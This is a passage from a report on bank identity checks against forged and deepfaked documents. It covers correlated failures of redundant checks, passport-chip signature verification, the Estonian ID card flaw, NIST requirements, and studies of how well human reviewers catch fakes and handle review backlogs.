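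Limits on new accounts put a ceiling on each loss. The total is roughly:

banks affected × forged accounts per bank per day × days until the flaw is fixed × loss per account

With invented figures of 40 banks and five forged accounts a day at each, the total depends heavily on the last two terms.

| Days until fixed | Loss per account | Forged accounts | Total loss | Loss per bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
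| 14 | £500 | 2,800 | £1.4 million | £35,000 |
| 180 | £500 | 36,000 | £18 million | £450,000 |
| 180 | £5,000 | 36,000 | £180 million | £4.5 million |

Even the worst of these wouldn't threaten a large bank, and the real figure per account may be low. The Amsterdam fraudster had to pay ABN AMRO an average of about €280 per account, though that may leave out losses to victims of his associates' phone scams. The case for containment is therefore fairly strong if the worry is a financial crisis. It would weaken if banks began to offer large loans within minutes of an automated check, because each missed forgery would then cost far more before anyone noticed.

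It is much weaker for the people whose names are on the accounts. In the middle row, 36,000 people could have a bank account they know nothing about, and the bank's limits don't clear their names. Mr H had to collect letters from one business after another to show that he was a victim, and HSBC still argued that it was up to him to sort out the debts.

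## Does adding more checks help?

A second check usually catches some of the forgeries that the first misses, but often far fewer than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest. It helps most when it relies on different evidence, such as the signature in a passport chip or a letter to the customer's registered address. A badly chosen check can turn away honest people, give staff false confidence or add a new way for the system to fail.

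### One program, written 27 times

In the late 1970s, software engineers began trying to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. If each version fails on different inputs, two correct versions can outvote a faulty one. Airbus used a pair of programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310, and Swedish State Railways used a pair that turned signals red if the two programs disagreed. Supporters assumed that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes.

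Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

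Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given how often each version failed, about 126 such inputs would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Three or more versions failed together on 704 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. Fewer than one of these 704 would be expected by chance.

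Some of the programmers made the same mistake when testing whether three points lie on a straight line. They measured the angle at one of the points and checked for zero, but forgot about 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Separating the programmers didn't prevent such overlaps, because the shared faults appeared at both universities.

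Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students criticized the experiment for using small classroom programs written without the strict rules the method requires. They also argued that their own study had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that published failure rates, and that they could find no sign that the latest UCLA study had tested for independence. They also pointed out that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so counting identical faults misses some shared failures.

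Their best argument was a replication in which a team led by NASA, including one of the critics, ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also found that failures were not independent. That seems to settle the narrow question of whether such programs fail independently, although all these programs were small and students wrote most of them.

The reply also contains good evidence that voting works. A single version failed on an average of 700 inputs per million, while a majority vote among three failed on about 40, a roughly 17-fold reduction despite the shared mistakes. Based on the published failure rates, a vote would have failed on only about one input per million if the errors had been unrelated.

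*Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that AI has made extra versions easy to write and that people are experimenting with the method again. But if a single language model writes all the versions, they may share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

Aircraft software has to be so reliable that nobody could run enough tests to show that two versions fail independently, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. But identity checks fail often enough for a bank to measure directly how often two of them miss the same forgery. If 1% of forgeries get past both checks, a test with 1,000 known forgeries should turn up about ten shared misses.

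### When two checks disagree

A bank with two checks also has to decide what to do when only one flags a document. Suppose each check misses 10% of forgeries and wrongly flags 10% of genuine documents, the most that NIST allows. The table shows the results if the checks' errors are unrelated, and if both kinds of error have a correlation of 0.35, the highest that Ali found between two image detectors.

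| Rule | Missed forgeries, unrelated errors | False alarms, unrelated errors | Missed forgeries, correlated errors | False alarms, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Reject if either check flags | 1% | 19% | 4% | 16% |
| Reject only if both flag | 19% | 1% | 16% | 4% |

Neither rule reduces both kinds of error. If 1% of a million applicants used forgeries and the two checks' errors were unrelated, rejecting anyone whom either check flagged would stop 900 more forgeries than a single check, but it would also turn away another 89,100 honest people. Adding a third check and taking a majority vote would cut both error rates to 2.8%, but only if all three checks' errors were unrelated.

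A bank can avoid much of this trade-off by asking flagged customers for a different kind of evidence. An honest customer with a worn licence might fail a second image check for the same reason she failed the first, but she could still pass by letting the app read her passport chip.

### How a backup can backfire

In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because they had all taken in volcanic ash. The plane could fly fairly safely on one engine, and the industry thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. Downer (2009) uses the case in *When Failure is an Option* to show how engineers can overestimate the safety that backups provide. Two forgery detectors can fail together in a similar way when both receive the same blurred phone video.

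Maintenance can also make separate parts fail together. Downer describes an airliner whose three engines all leaked oil because the same staff had refitted the oil lines without seals. Airlines that fly twin-engined planes over wide oceans must now have different people do the same job on each engine. A bank could similarly have separate teams set the thresholds for its document check and its account monitoring.

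Extra parts also make a system more complex. The system needs a manager, a part that detects when a component fails and decides how to respond, and Downer points out that giving the manager a backup would require another manager. The combined image detector that Singh and colleagues studied handled failures poorly because its software replaced invalid scores without alerting anyone. Designers can also misjudge how a part will fail. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth pitched upwards because a faulty sensor sent a high voltage to a computer whose designers had expected a failed sensor to send none. A bank's designers need to decide what the system should do if a liveness check returns no result, and then test that it does so.

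Adding a backup can increase the overall risk. Downer imagines a plane that needs only one working engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines the chance of disaster is about 2.8%, and with four it is 3.9%, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. In identity checks, each new supplier that stores passport photos gives thieves another place to steal them from.

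The political scientist Scott Sagan applied similar reasoning to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of September 11 led to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites. An extra guard might be working with the attackers. Each guard may also assume that a colleague will deal with a problem, which Sagan called social shirking. And managers who feel safer may take more risks elsewhere. A bank might likewise relax its document check because it expects account monitoring to catch fraudsters later, while the monitoring team assumes that every customer has passed a sound check.

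In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed with the warning but doubted that these effects were as strong as Sagan's example implied. In that example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried a proportional reduction instead. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops an attack, if the guards succeed or fail independently.

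| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second guard helps under all three assumptions, but adding a sixth is either disastrous or makes almost no difference, depending on the assumption. Bunn knew of no public data on which assumption is most realistic, and recommended using mock attacks to find out. A later simulation, Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008), supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions. Bunn's objection seems right, because Sagan identified real ways for redundancy to fail but did not show that they usually outweigh its benefits.

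### Why it works on aircraft carriers

Some organisations use redundancy successfully. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea*, studied how the US Navy lands planes on ships. Before each landing, the crew must set four engines that control the arresting cables to suit the plane's weight and speed. The crew calls out the settings, two separate stations repeat them, and as many as a dozen people may be listening. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 of these landings, with about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had cost it an aircraft.

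The Navy also works against the problems that Sagan later described. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to stop flight operations if something looks wrong, and superiors don't punish a sailor who turns out to be mistaken. Many officers know several jobs besides their own. Some units normally work below capacity, so they can take over when another unit fails.

These habits can break down. According to APSF (2003), a US submarine hit a Japanese fishing boat partly because the sonar operator and a technician did not question their captain, even though their jobs required it. *Organizing for Reliability* also cautions that the original research covered parts of larger organisations, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole.

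Carrier crews also learn which precautions work, because a wrong cable setting is likely to become obvious within seconds. A bank may not discover a missed forgery for months, if ever, so its staff can go on trusting a second check that adds almost no protection.

### What the second check shares with the first

The possible additions to an image check differ mainly in how much they have in common with it.

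| Second check | What it shares with the image check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Another image detector | The same picture, and perhaps the same training data | Forgeries that are hard for both |
| Device and behaviour signals | The applicant's phone and connection | Simulated devices, hired stand-ins |
| Search of the issuer's records | Details read from the same document | A real person's stolen details |
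| Issuer-signed credential | Often the same face comparison | Stolen documents, fraud when the credential was issued |
| Contact at a known address or number | Nothing, if the bank found the address itself | Stolen post, a hijacked phone number |

Another image detector is the easiest check to add, because the customer doesn't have to do anything more. How much it helps depends partly on its training data. In the model that Cohen and colleagues analyse, detectors trained on separate random samples make independent errors on any given case. If each detector has a 20% chance of missing a particular forgery, three trained on separate samples have a 0.8% chance of all missing it. Separate data helps less against new forging tools, which none of the samples cover.

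Device signals can expose a forgery that looks perfect. According to the World Economic Forum, face-swapping tools running on a fraudster's own machine produce little network traffic, but feeding their output into a remote check can leave a recognisable pattern. Device signals are a useful obstacle, but fraudsters can disguise their phones and connections and practise evading them.

A bank can also search for an applicant's face among its existing customers. This might have linked the Amsterdam fraudster's applications, since he altered pictures of himself. NIST allows such a search to produce a false match for at most one person in 1,000. That could still mean 1,000 wrongly suspected people among a million honest applicants, so NIST requires a person to review the match before a firm refuses anyone because of it.

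Contacting the customer separately is slow but hard to defeat with a better forged image. NIST requires firms to notify people after a successful identity check, normally by post or phone, and to explain how to dispute it. Such a letter could have alerted the victims in Amsterdam if the bank had taken their addresses from official records rather than from the fraudster. The letter arrives after the check, so it prevents losses only if the bank limits the account in the meantime.

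### How software verifies a passport chip

An issuer-signed credential is identity data digitally signed by the authority that issued it. The best-known example is the data on a passport chip, which a phone that can read contactless cards can check in a few seconds.

1. The app reads the document number, birth date and expiry date from the passport's printed page and uses them to unlock the chip. Some documents use a separate printed number instead.
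2. It copies the holder's details and portrait from the chip, along with a signed list of hashes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
3. It calculates new hashes from the details and portrait and compares them with the list.
4. It checks the signature on the list, using the passport authority's public key.
5. It checks that the issuing country has vouched for that key, using a national certificate that the bank or its supplier obtained from a trusted source. It should also check that the country has not withdrawn the key.
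6. If the chip supports it, the app sends a random challenge. The chip answers using a secret key that never leaves it, which shows that the app is dealing with the original chip and not a copy of its data.
7. The app compares the applicant's live face with the signed portrait.

The signature works because one key can create it and a different key can check it. In a simplified version of RSA, a common method, the passport authority turns the list of hashes into a number h and calculates the signature s:

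s = hᵈ mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The authority keeps d secret and publishes n and another number, e. Anyone can then check that:

sᵉ mod n = h

Altering even one pixel of the portrait changes its hash, so the signature no longer matches. To sign a new portrait, a forger would need the authority's private key, or a flaw in the signature method or in how the authority uses it. A more realistic AI-generated face doesn't help the forger produce a valid signature.

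### What a valid signature leaves open

A thief with a stolen passport can pass the first six steps using the genuine chip. That leaves only the face comparison, which a deepfake of the owner may pass. But because the app checks the chip, the thief needs the passport itself, or at least the data on its chip if the app skips the sixth step.

A signature is also only as reliable as the process that led to it. If an applicant gives the passport office a morph of two people's faces, the office may sign it, and both people could then match the photo on a valid chip. A signature also can't stop someone from lending out their real identity, as the American defence contractor did.

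Some honest customers have no passport, or their phone can't read its chip. If the bank lets them send a photograph instead, fraudsters can claim to have the same problem, and the strong check protects only the people who choose it. The bank needs another route that is slower but comparably secure, such as a branch visit. Once most customers use the chip, the bank can examine the rest more carefully.

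### Estonia's 760,000 cards

Cryptographic checks can fail together too. Estonians use the chip in their identity card to log in to government services and banks, and to sign contracts. In late August 2017, researchers told the authorities about a flaw that affected some 760,000 cards, in a country of 1.3 million people.

The cards used RSA, in which n is the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can work out the primes can calculate the secret number d. The card's software chose primes with a hidden pattern, which made it feasible to find them with a lot of computing power, when it should have been practically impossible. In principle, an attacker could have used a cardholder's public key to calculate d and sign as that person without access to the card. The chipmaker, Infineon, had supplied the same faulty code for other products, including identity cards elsewhere in Europe and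 security chips in laptops.

Estonia closed its public directory of keys to make an attack harder, and prepared an update that replaced the RSA keys with a different kind. On 3 November it suspended the digital certificates of affected cards whose owners had not updated them. Owners who had signed up for Mobile-ID, a separate system that keeps its keys on a phone's SIM card, could still log in with that. All of them could still show the card in person. The authorities knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

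The affected cards were a monoculture because they all had the same weakness. Estonia coped because it had about two months' warning, had a second route that did not depend on the faulty chip, and knew exactly which cards to replace. A bank that discovers a blind spot in its forgery detector has no comparable list of the cases affected.

### The EU identity wallet

The European Union wants signed credentials to become routine. A law passed in 2024 requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by late December 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds signed credentials, such as proof of identity or a driving licence, and lets the owner share only the details a firm needs. Individuals can choose whether to use one. Banks and many other firms that must use strong customer authentication have about a year longer to start accepting it. In early December 2026 the wallet was still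 being launched, and a European bank could not yet rely on most of its customers having one.

The wallet moves much of the risk to the identity check at setup. A fraudster who passes that check with a deepfake gets a genuine signed credential in the victim's name, which firms across the EU will have good reason to trust. The law requires wallets to meet the highest of the EU's three levels of assurance, which should make this difficult. But the French and German cybersecurity agencies devoted their 2025 paper on remote identity proofing to this step, and many of the weaknesses they describe are ones banks already face.

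### What NIST requires of image checks

Many firms will keep checking photographs and video for years. The latest version of NIST's guidelines, SP 800-63-4, added controls against injection attacks and forged media. Besides the tests for virtual cameras and simulated devices described earlier, NIST requires a remote face check to include a liveness check that accepts fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks. Independent organisations must test the software periodically. Its accuracy for any demographic group may be at most 25% worse than its overall accuracy, and firms must publish the results.

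NIST's new identity-proofing rules require some remote checks to also analyse images and video for signs of AI generation, according to iProov (2025), which sells face verification. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, published certification criteria for the new rules in March 2026, as Biometric Update reports in *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

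The limits look stricter when the two checks are combined. A system that accepted 10% of forged documents and 7% of impostors would let 0.7% of attackers through both checks if the errors were unrelated. A correlation of only 0.1 between the errors would roughly double that, to about 1.5%. Some correlation is likely, because a fraudster who can afford a good document can probably afford a good face swap. The 7% limit does not cover injected video.

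### Evidence from real frauds

KnowBe4 and Amazon both caught impostors by monitoring their work computers, which provided evidence that the hiring process had never examined. These cases fit the argument for varied checks, but they are weak evidence of how much such checks reduce fraud, because an impostor who got past every check would not appear among them. Counts of blocked applicants, such as Amazon's, don't show how many of those applicants a simpler process would also have stopped.

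A bank could get a much better answer from a randomised trial. Suppose it gives 100,000 applicants its usual check and another 100,000 the usual check plus chip reading, then follows both groups for a year. If it confirms 100 frauds in the first group and 50 in the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The trial would still miss frauds that nobody discovered, and the bank would also need to count the honest people who gave up or could not complete the extra step.

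Even a clear success at one bank might overstate the benefit to everyone else, because some of the 50 missing fraudsters may have applied to a bank that still accepted photographs.

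## Can people catch what the machines miss?

People catch some forgeries that software misses, but they also miss many. In the newest test, volunteers recognised only about half of the AI-generated video clips. In an older test, experienced passport officers accepted one impostor in seven. A reviewer who can telephone the customer or handle the original document should do better than one who only looks again at a picture the software has already checked.

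Reviewers have to decide whether two images, such as a passport portrait and a selfie, show the same person, and whether an image is real. People often confuse these two tasks. Anyone comparing the pictures could have caught the Amsterdam fraudster when he sent a man's selfie with a woman's identity document. But a good deepfake of the woman would have matched her portrait, so the reviewer would have had to notice that a program had made it.

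### Comparing two faces

*Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of thirty officers at the Sydney passport office. Students came up to each officer one at a time, and the officer pulled up a photo of either that student or a lookalike and had ten seconds to accept or reject it. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photos and wrongly accepted 14% of the false ones. NIST allows face-matching software one false match in 10,000, but that limit covers comparisons between people who need not look alike.

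In some ways the test was easier than the job. The photos were only days old, and the researchers had to pick lookalikes from just 17 students of each sex, while a fraudster can search much more widely. More experienced officers did no better. In a later test with pairs of photographs, 27 officers took longer than 38 students but were no more accurate overall. White and colleagues suspect that experience doesn't help because officers rarely find out when they were wrong. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* that passport officers in a German study did beat novices, but that the longest-serving officers tended to do worse.

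Specialists with plenty of time do better. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested five groups of people and four algorithms on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The groups included forensic facial examiners, whose comparisons can serve as evidence in court, super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, and students. Everyone except the students had three months to finish. The scores below are AUROCs, here the chance that a same-person pair gets a higher rating than a pair showing different people.

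| Who judged the pairs | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 93% |
| Facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons for police | 87% |
| Super-recognisers | 83% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 76% |
| Students | 68% |
| Best algorithm (from 2017) | 96% |
| One examiner averaged with the best algorithm | 100% |

Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores worked better than averaging two examiners' ratings, probably because the examiner and the algorithm made different mistakes. The researchers did the averaging afterwards, so the examiners never saw the algorithm's scores.

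The perfect median is less impressive than it looks. Comparing each of the 12 same-person pairs with each of the 8 different-person pairs gives only 96 comparisons, and the algorithm alone got about 92 of them right. Combining the two also helps only if the algorithm is good. Averaging an examiner's ratings with those of the weakest algorithm, which scored 68%, was no better than using the examiner alone.

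### Telling real from generated

People have historically done little better than guessing on the second task. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found a figure of 55.5% (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 62.1%). This seems to be the share of fakes that people recognised, so it leaves out how often they called genuine material fake. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces and found 56.1% accuracy. They concluded that people beat chance, whereas Diel and colleagues couldn't rule out guessing, but the two estimates are almost the same and both are too low to reassure a bank.

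Both averages draw heavily on fakes from older tools. Even *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used faces from StyleGAN2, an early generator, and videos from a 2020 collection. Students classified 49% of the faces correctly, while a detector classified 97% correctly. On the videos, students outperformed a different detector, 63% to 49%. These results are now mostly of historical interest.

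Shykula and colleagues also included people in their test of recent generators. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, labelled silent five-second clips as real or fake. Half of the 30 clips in each session were genuine, and the rest were a mix of new fakes and fakes from two older collections. The volunteers recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from the two older collections but only 52.6% of the new ones. They did about equally well on genuine clips from all three sources, so the drop seems to come from better fakes rather than more careless volunteers.

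The results varied greatly by generator. The table shows them alongside the AUROC of the study's strongest detector. The two measures are on different scales, so only their patterns across generators can be compared.

| Generator | Fakes that people recognised | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 66.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | 88.3% |
| Kling 3.0 | 58.5% | 71.0% |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 76.6% |
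| Wan 2.2, starting from a real frame | 33.6% | 66.1% |
| LTX 2.3, starting from a real frame | 25.2% | 81.5% |

People called 24% of the genuine clips and 25.2% of the LTX clips fake, about what one would expect if they couldn't tell the two apart. But the detector did better on the LTX clips than on most others. It did worse on Grok's clips, which people usually recognised as fake.

Clips that start from a real frame are the closest to a fraudster animating a stolen photo, and they fooled people most. Across the three open generators, volunteers recognised 35% of these clips as fake, compared with 47% of the clips the same generators made from a written description. A bank's reviewer may have more to go on than a silent five-second clip, such as whether the applicant turned her head when asked. But Shykula and colleagues' volunteers knew they were looking for fakes, and half the clips they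 saw were fake.

### Do people and software make different mistakes?

The contrast between LTX and Grok suggests that people and detectors notice different things. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) tested this more directly with 200 online volunteers and 95 versions of academic detectors. The researchers used 1,000 videos from DF40, a standard collection, and 1,000 based on phone recordings people had made at home. Half of each set was fake. They combined about six human ratings per video, giving more weight to the more accurate volunteers, and combined the detectors' scores in the same way.

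| Who judged the videos | Accuracy on DF40 | Accuracy on home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| About six people combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| All 95 detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Adding the detectors helped on DF40 but not on the home videos, where the detectors were close to guessing. This fits Phillips and colleagues' result with their weakest algorithm. Reaching roughly 90% also took about six people per video, and few banks would pay six reviewers to watch every selfie.

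Postiglione and colleagues report that the worst errors of people and detectors were statistically independent, because no video badly fooled both. This is weak evidence, because moderately related errors would often have produced no overlap either. On DF40, people as a group were badly wrong about 19 videos and the detectors about only one, so the overlap expected by chance was 0.02 videos. On the home videos, it was 0.09. The gain in accuracy on DF40 is better evidence that people and detectors complement each other.

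Volunteers mostly mistook fakes for genuine videos, while detectors mostly flagged genuine videos as fake. If a bank's staff err like the volunteers and its software errs like the detectors, human review will be better at clearing honest customers whom the software wrongly flagged than at finding forgeries it missed.

In face matching, people and software seem to agree more about what is difficult. Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between people's similarity ratings and an algorithm's for pairs of images showing the same person. They also describe an earlier study in which people tended to struggle with the same pairs as the software. An impostor who fools the software may therefore be harder than average for a person to catch.

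### Rare fakes are easier to miss

In most experiments half of the items are fake, but in a bank's queue hardly any are. Papesh and Goldinger tested how this difference affects face matching in 2014. According to Mueller and colleagues, participants missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs showed different people, and nearly 50% when only one pair in ten did.

People who see one genuine case after another come to expect the next to be genuine, so they need stronger evidence before objecting. They raise fewer false alarms but let more impostors through. Researchers have also seen this effect in professionals, but it doesn't always appear. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) cites two studies that found no significant difference in performance when mismatches were rare, though participants in at least one of them still became more willing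 to accept a match.

In the earlier example of a bank with two thresholds, only 21 of the 2,298 documents that staff received were forged, a much smaller share than in Papesh and Goldinger's experiment. If staff missed half of the forgeries, as the participants in that experiment did, about ten would get through.

A bank could slip known forgeries into the queue to keep reviewers alert. To reach an even mix, it would have to add 2,256, nearly doubling the work. Adding fifty would do little to change what reviewers expect, but would be enough to estimate roughly how many forgeries they miss. The bank could also tell reviewers which planted forgeries they missed, giving them the feedback that the passport officers lacked.

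### When the software answers first

Reviewers who know the software's decision tend to shift their own towards it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to judge on paper whether pairs of faces showed the same person. Some volunteers saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another human. Every pair had one label in some versions of the test and the opposite label in others, so the labels were wrong half the time.

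The researchers used two measures to separate skill from willingness to accept a match:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of same-person pairs that volunteers accepted, and F is the share of different-person pairs that they accepted. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means people are better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, and a lower c means they are more willing to accept a pair.

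| Label on the pair | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels changed how much similarity volunteers wanted before accepting a pair, but had no clear effect on d′, so volunteers were still looking at the faces. Labels from a supposed human had practically the same effect as those from a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement. A second reviewer who reads the first reviewer's verdict is therefore open to the same influence.

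Suppose software wrongly passes 1,000 impostors and a person then checks them all. At the rates in the table, a reviewer who didn't know the software's verdict would accept 190 of them. A reviewer who had seen "same person" would accept 250, but would still stop the other 750. The true numbers accepted are probably higher in both cases, since impostors who fool software may also be harder for people to spot. Even so, seeing the verdict seems to do less harm than the rarity of impostors, which doubled the misses in Papesh and Goldinger's experiment.

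The influence is also hard to resist. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people labels from an invented algorithm, and participants followed them even when told to ignore them, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025). The later paper also found that people rely on the software more when they are in a hurry. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's verdict swayed people more when masks hid part of the face. A dark or blurred selfie might have the same effect.

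People also overrule software that is right. Mueller and colleagues gave volunteers 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatched, along with the answers of an algorithm that got every pair right. The volunteers knew that it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. They improved with its help, but they often overruled it, and none matched its perfect score. One group saw the algorithm's similarity score, while another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but those who saw only the verdict were more willing to accept a pair as a match, so they missed more impostors. If a bank shows its staff the software's result, it should include the similarity score.

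Research on deepfakes suggests the same. Postiglione and colleagues cite a study by Groh and colleagues, among others, as evidence that people and a model together can do better than either alone, but that the model's errors can mislead people.

### Training and choosing reviewers

Training seems to help a little. Diel and colleagues found that detection rose to about 65% in experiments that tried to improve it, and Stockner and colleagues found 62%. Diel and colleagues' figure combines training with other kinds of help, such as AI support and images altered to exaggerate a deepfake's flaws, so training alone may help less. In *Warning* (2023), a study of generated speech, people's AUROC rose only from 73.8% to 75.5% when they heard examples of fakes beforehand. Nearly all the Sydney passport officers had taken a short course on comparing faces feature by feature, but they did no better than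 the students.

Choosing people by ability looks more promising, at least for comparing faces. Some of White and colleagues' participants made no errors, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%. These differences tend to persist when people take the same test again. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), seven super-recognisers scored 97% on a difficult matching test, compared with 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. Testing people is a better way to choose them than relying on job titles, because every specialist group in Phillips and colleagues' study included at least one person who scored below the typical student.

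Selecting reviewers for their ability to recognise faces could matter most where software searches a whole database for a face and, as NIST requires, a person reviews the possible matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), passport officers who did this work every day made errors on about half of the lists of possible matches and did no better than untrained students. On a similar test in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, super-recognisers got 76% right and students 46%.

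Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that analytical thinking, mood, digital skills and other traits did little to predict who was good at spotting deepfakes. Together with age, gender and whether the clip had sound, these traits explained about 10% of the differences in how well people judged videos and almost none for still faces. A bank that wants good deepfake spotters would have to test candidates on recent deepfakes.

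### What a reviewer can add

For the cases the examiner does see, the bank has two separate opinions to combine if she records her own judgement before the software's score appears. Howard and colleagues suggest a version in which a third party combines the examiner's decision with the algorithm's. It works only if she has to record her judgement first, because a reviewer who can look at the score will be tempted to.

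A reviewer who has only the same image as the machine can still add something, as the Grok clips show. But she can't recover detail that a phone camera never captured or that compression removed, so she may miss the flaws that Vinogradov found under magnification.

A reviewer's best chance is to find evidence outside the picture, because a fraudster may be using genuine documents, as in the Sedgwick case. Calling the person named on the application could expose a stolen identity, if the bank looks up the number itself. The voice on the call is weak evidence, since participants in *Warning* misjudged a quarter of the clips they heard. Questioning applicants can also fail, as it did when KnowBe4 interviewed a North Korean applicant by video four times without discovering the deception.

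These experiments measured only judgements of faces, images and sound, so any estimate of how much a telephone call or a look at the original catches still rests on reasoning. Most of the participants were students or online volunteers with nothing at stake. Professional fraud reviewers have better tools, an application file and a reason to be careful, but they also see far fewer forgeries per hundred cases than the participants did, and may seldom learn which ones they missed. None of the experiments tested such reviewers on forgeries from 2026 generators, so a bank would have to measure its own staff.

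An applicant whose identity is in doubt can't use a deepfake if she is sent to a branch, because she has to appear in person. Staff there can also tilt her passport to the light and feel the print, but they still have to compare a stranger with a photograph. The officers in Sydney accepted 14% of the false photos even with each applicant standing in front of them, so the branch should also read the passport's chip and have software compare the faces.

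## What happens when human review is overloaded or missing?

When human reviewers receive more cases than they can handle, honest people are usually harmed most. In December 2020 California stopped unemployment payments on 1.1 million claims because a supplier had flagged them as possible fraud, and about 600,000 turned out to be legitimate. Those claimants went unpaid for weeks because the state stopped payments before checking the claims.

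### Ten busy days and an 80-day backlog

Suppose a bank's review team can clear 1,000 cases a day and normally receives 900. Then an attack, or a stricter threshold on the bank's detector, raises arrivals to 1,800 a day for ten days. The backlog grows by 800 a day and reaches 8,000. Once arrivals return to normal, the team can clear only 100 old cases a day, so it needs another 80 days to catch up.

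If a team can clear c cases a day, normally receives n, and receives a during a surge lasting t days, the number of days it needs to recover is:

t × (a − c) / (c − n)

The bottom of the fraction is the team's spare capacity, and small changes in it make a large difference.

| Cases the team can clear per day | Share of capacity normally in use | Backlog after the surge | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
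| 1,000 | 90% | 8,000 | 80 |
| 1,100 | 82% | 7,000 | 35 |
| 1,200 | 75% | 6,000 | 20 |
| 1,400 | 64% | 4,000 | 8 |

If the original team takes cases in order, nobody waits much more than eight days, but about 90,000 applicants pass through the queue before it clears. They wait four days on average, and 72,000 of them applied after the surge was over. The 102,400 flags in the earlier example of a million checks would take this team more than 100 days to review.

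### Wait, reject or approve

A manager facing 8,000 unreviewed cases can make the applicants wait, reject them all, or approve them unchecked. The right choice depends on what caused the surge. If a stricter threshold caused it, most of the added cases are from honest people, so perhaps 1% of the backlog is forged. If an attack caused it, the extra 900 cases a day could all be forgeries, which would make about half of the backlog forged.

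| Choice | After a stricter threshold | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 7,920 honest people delayed | 4,000 honest people delayed |
| Reject all | 7,920 honest people refused, 80 forgeries stopped | 4,000 honest people refused, 4,000 forgeries stopped |
| Approve all | 80 forgeries accepted | 4,000 forgeries accepted |

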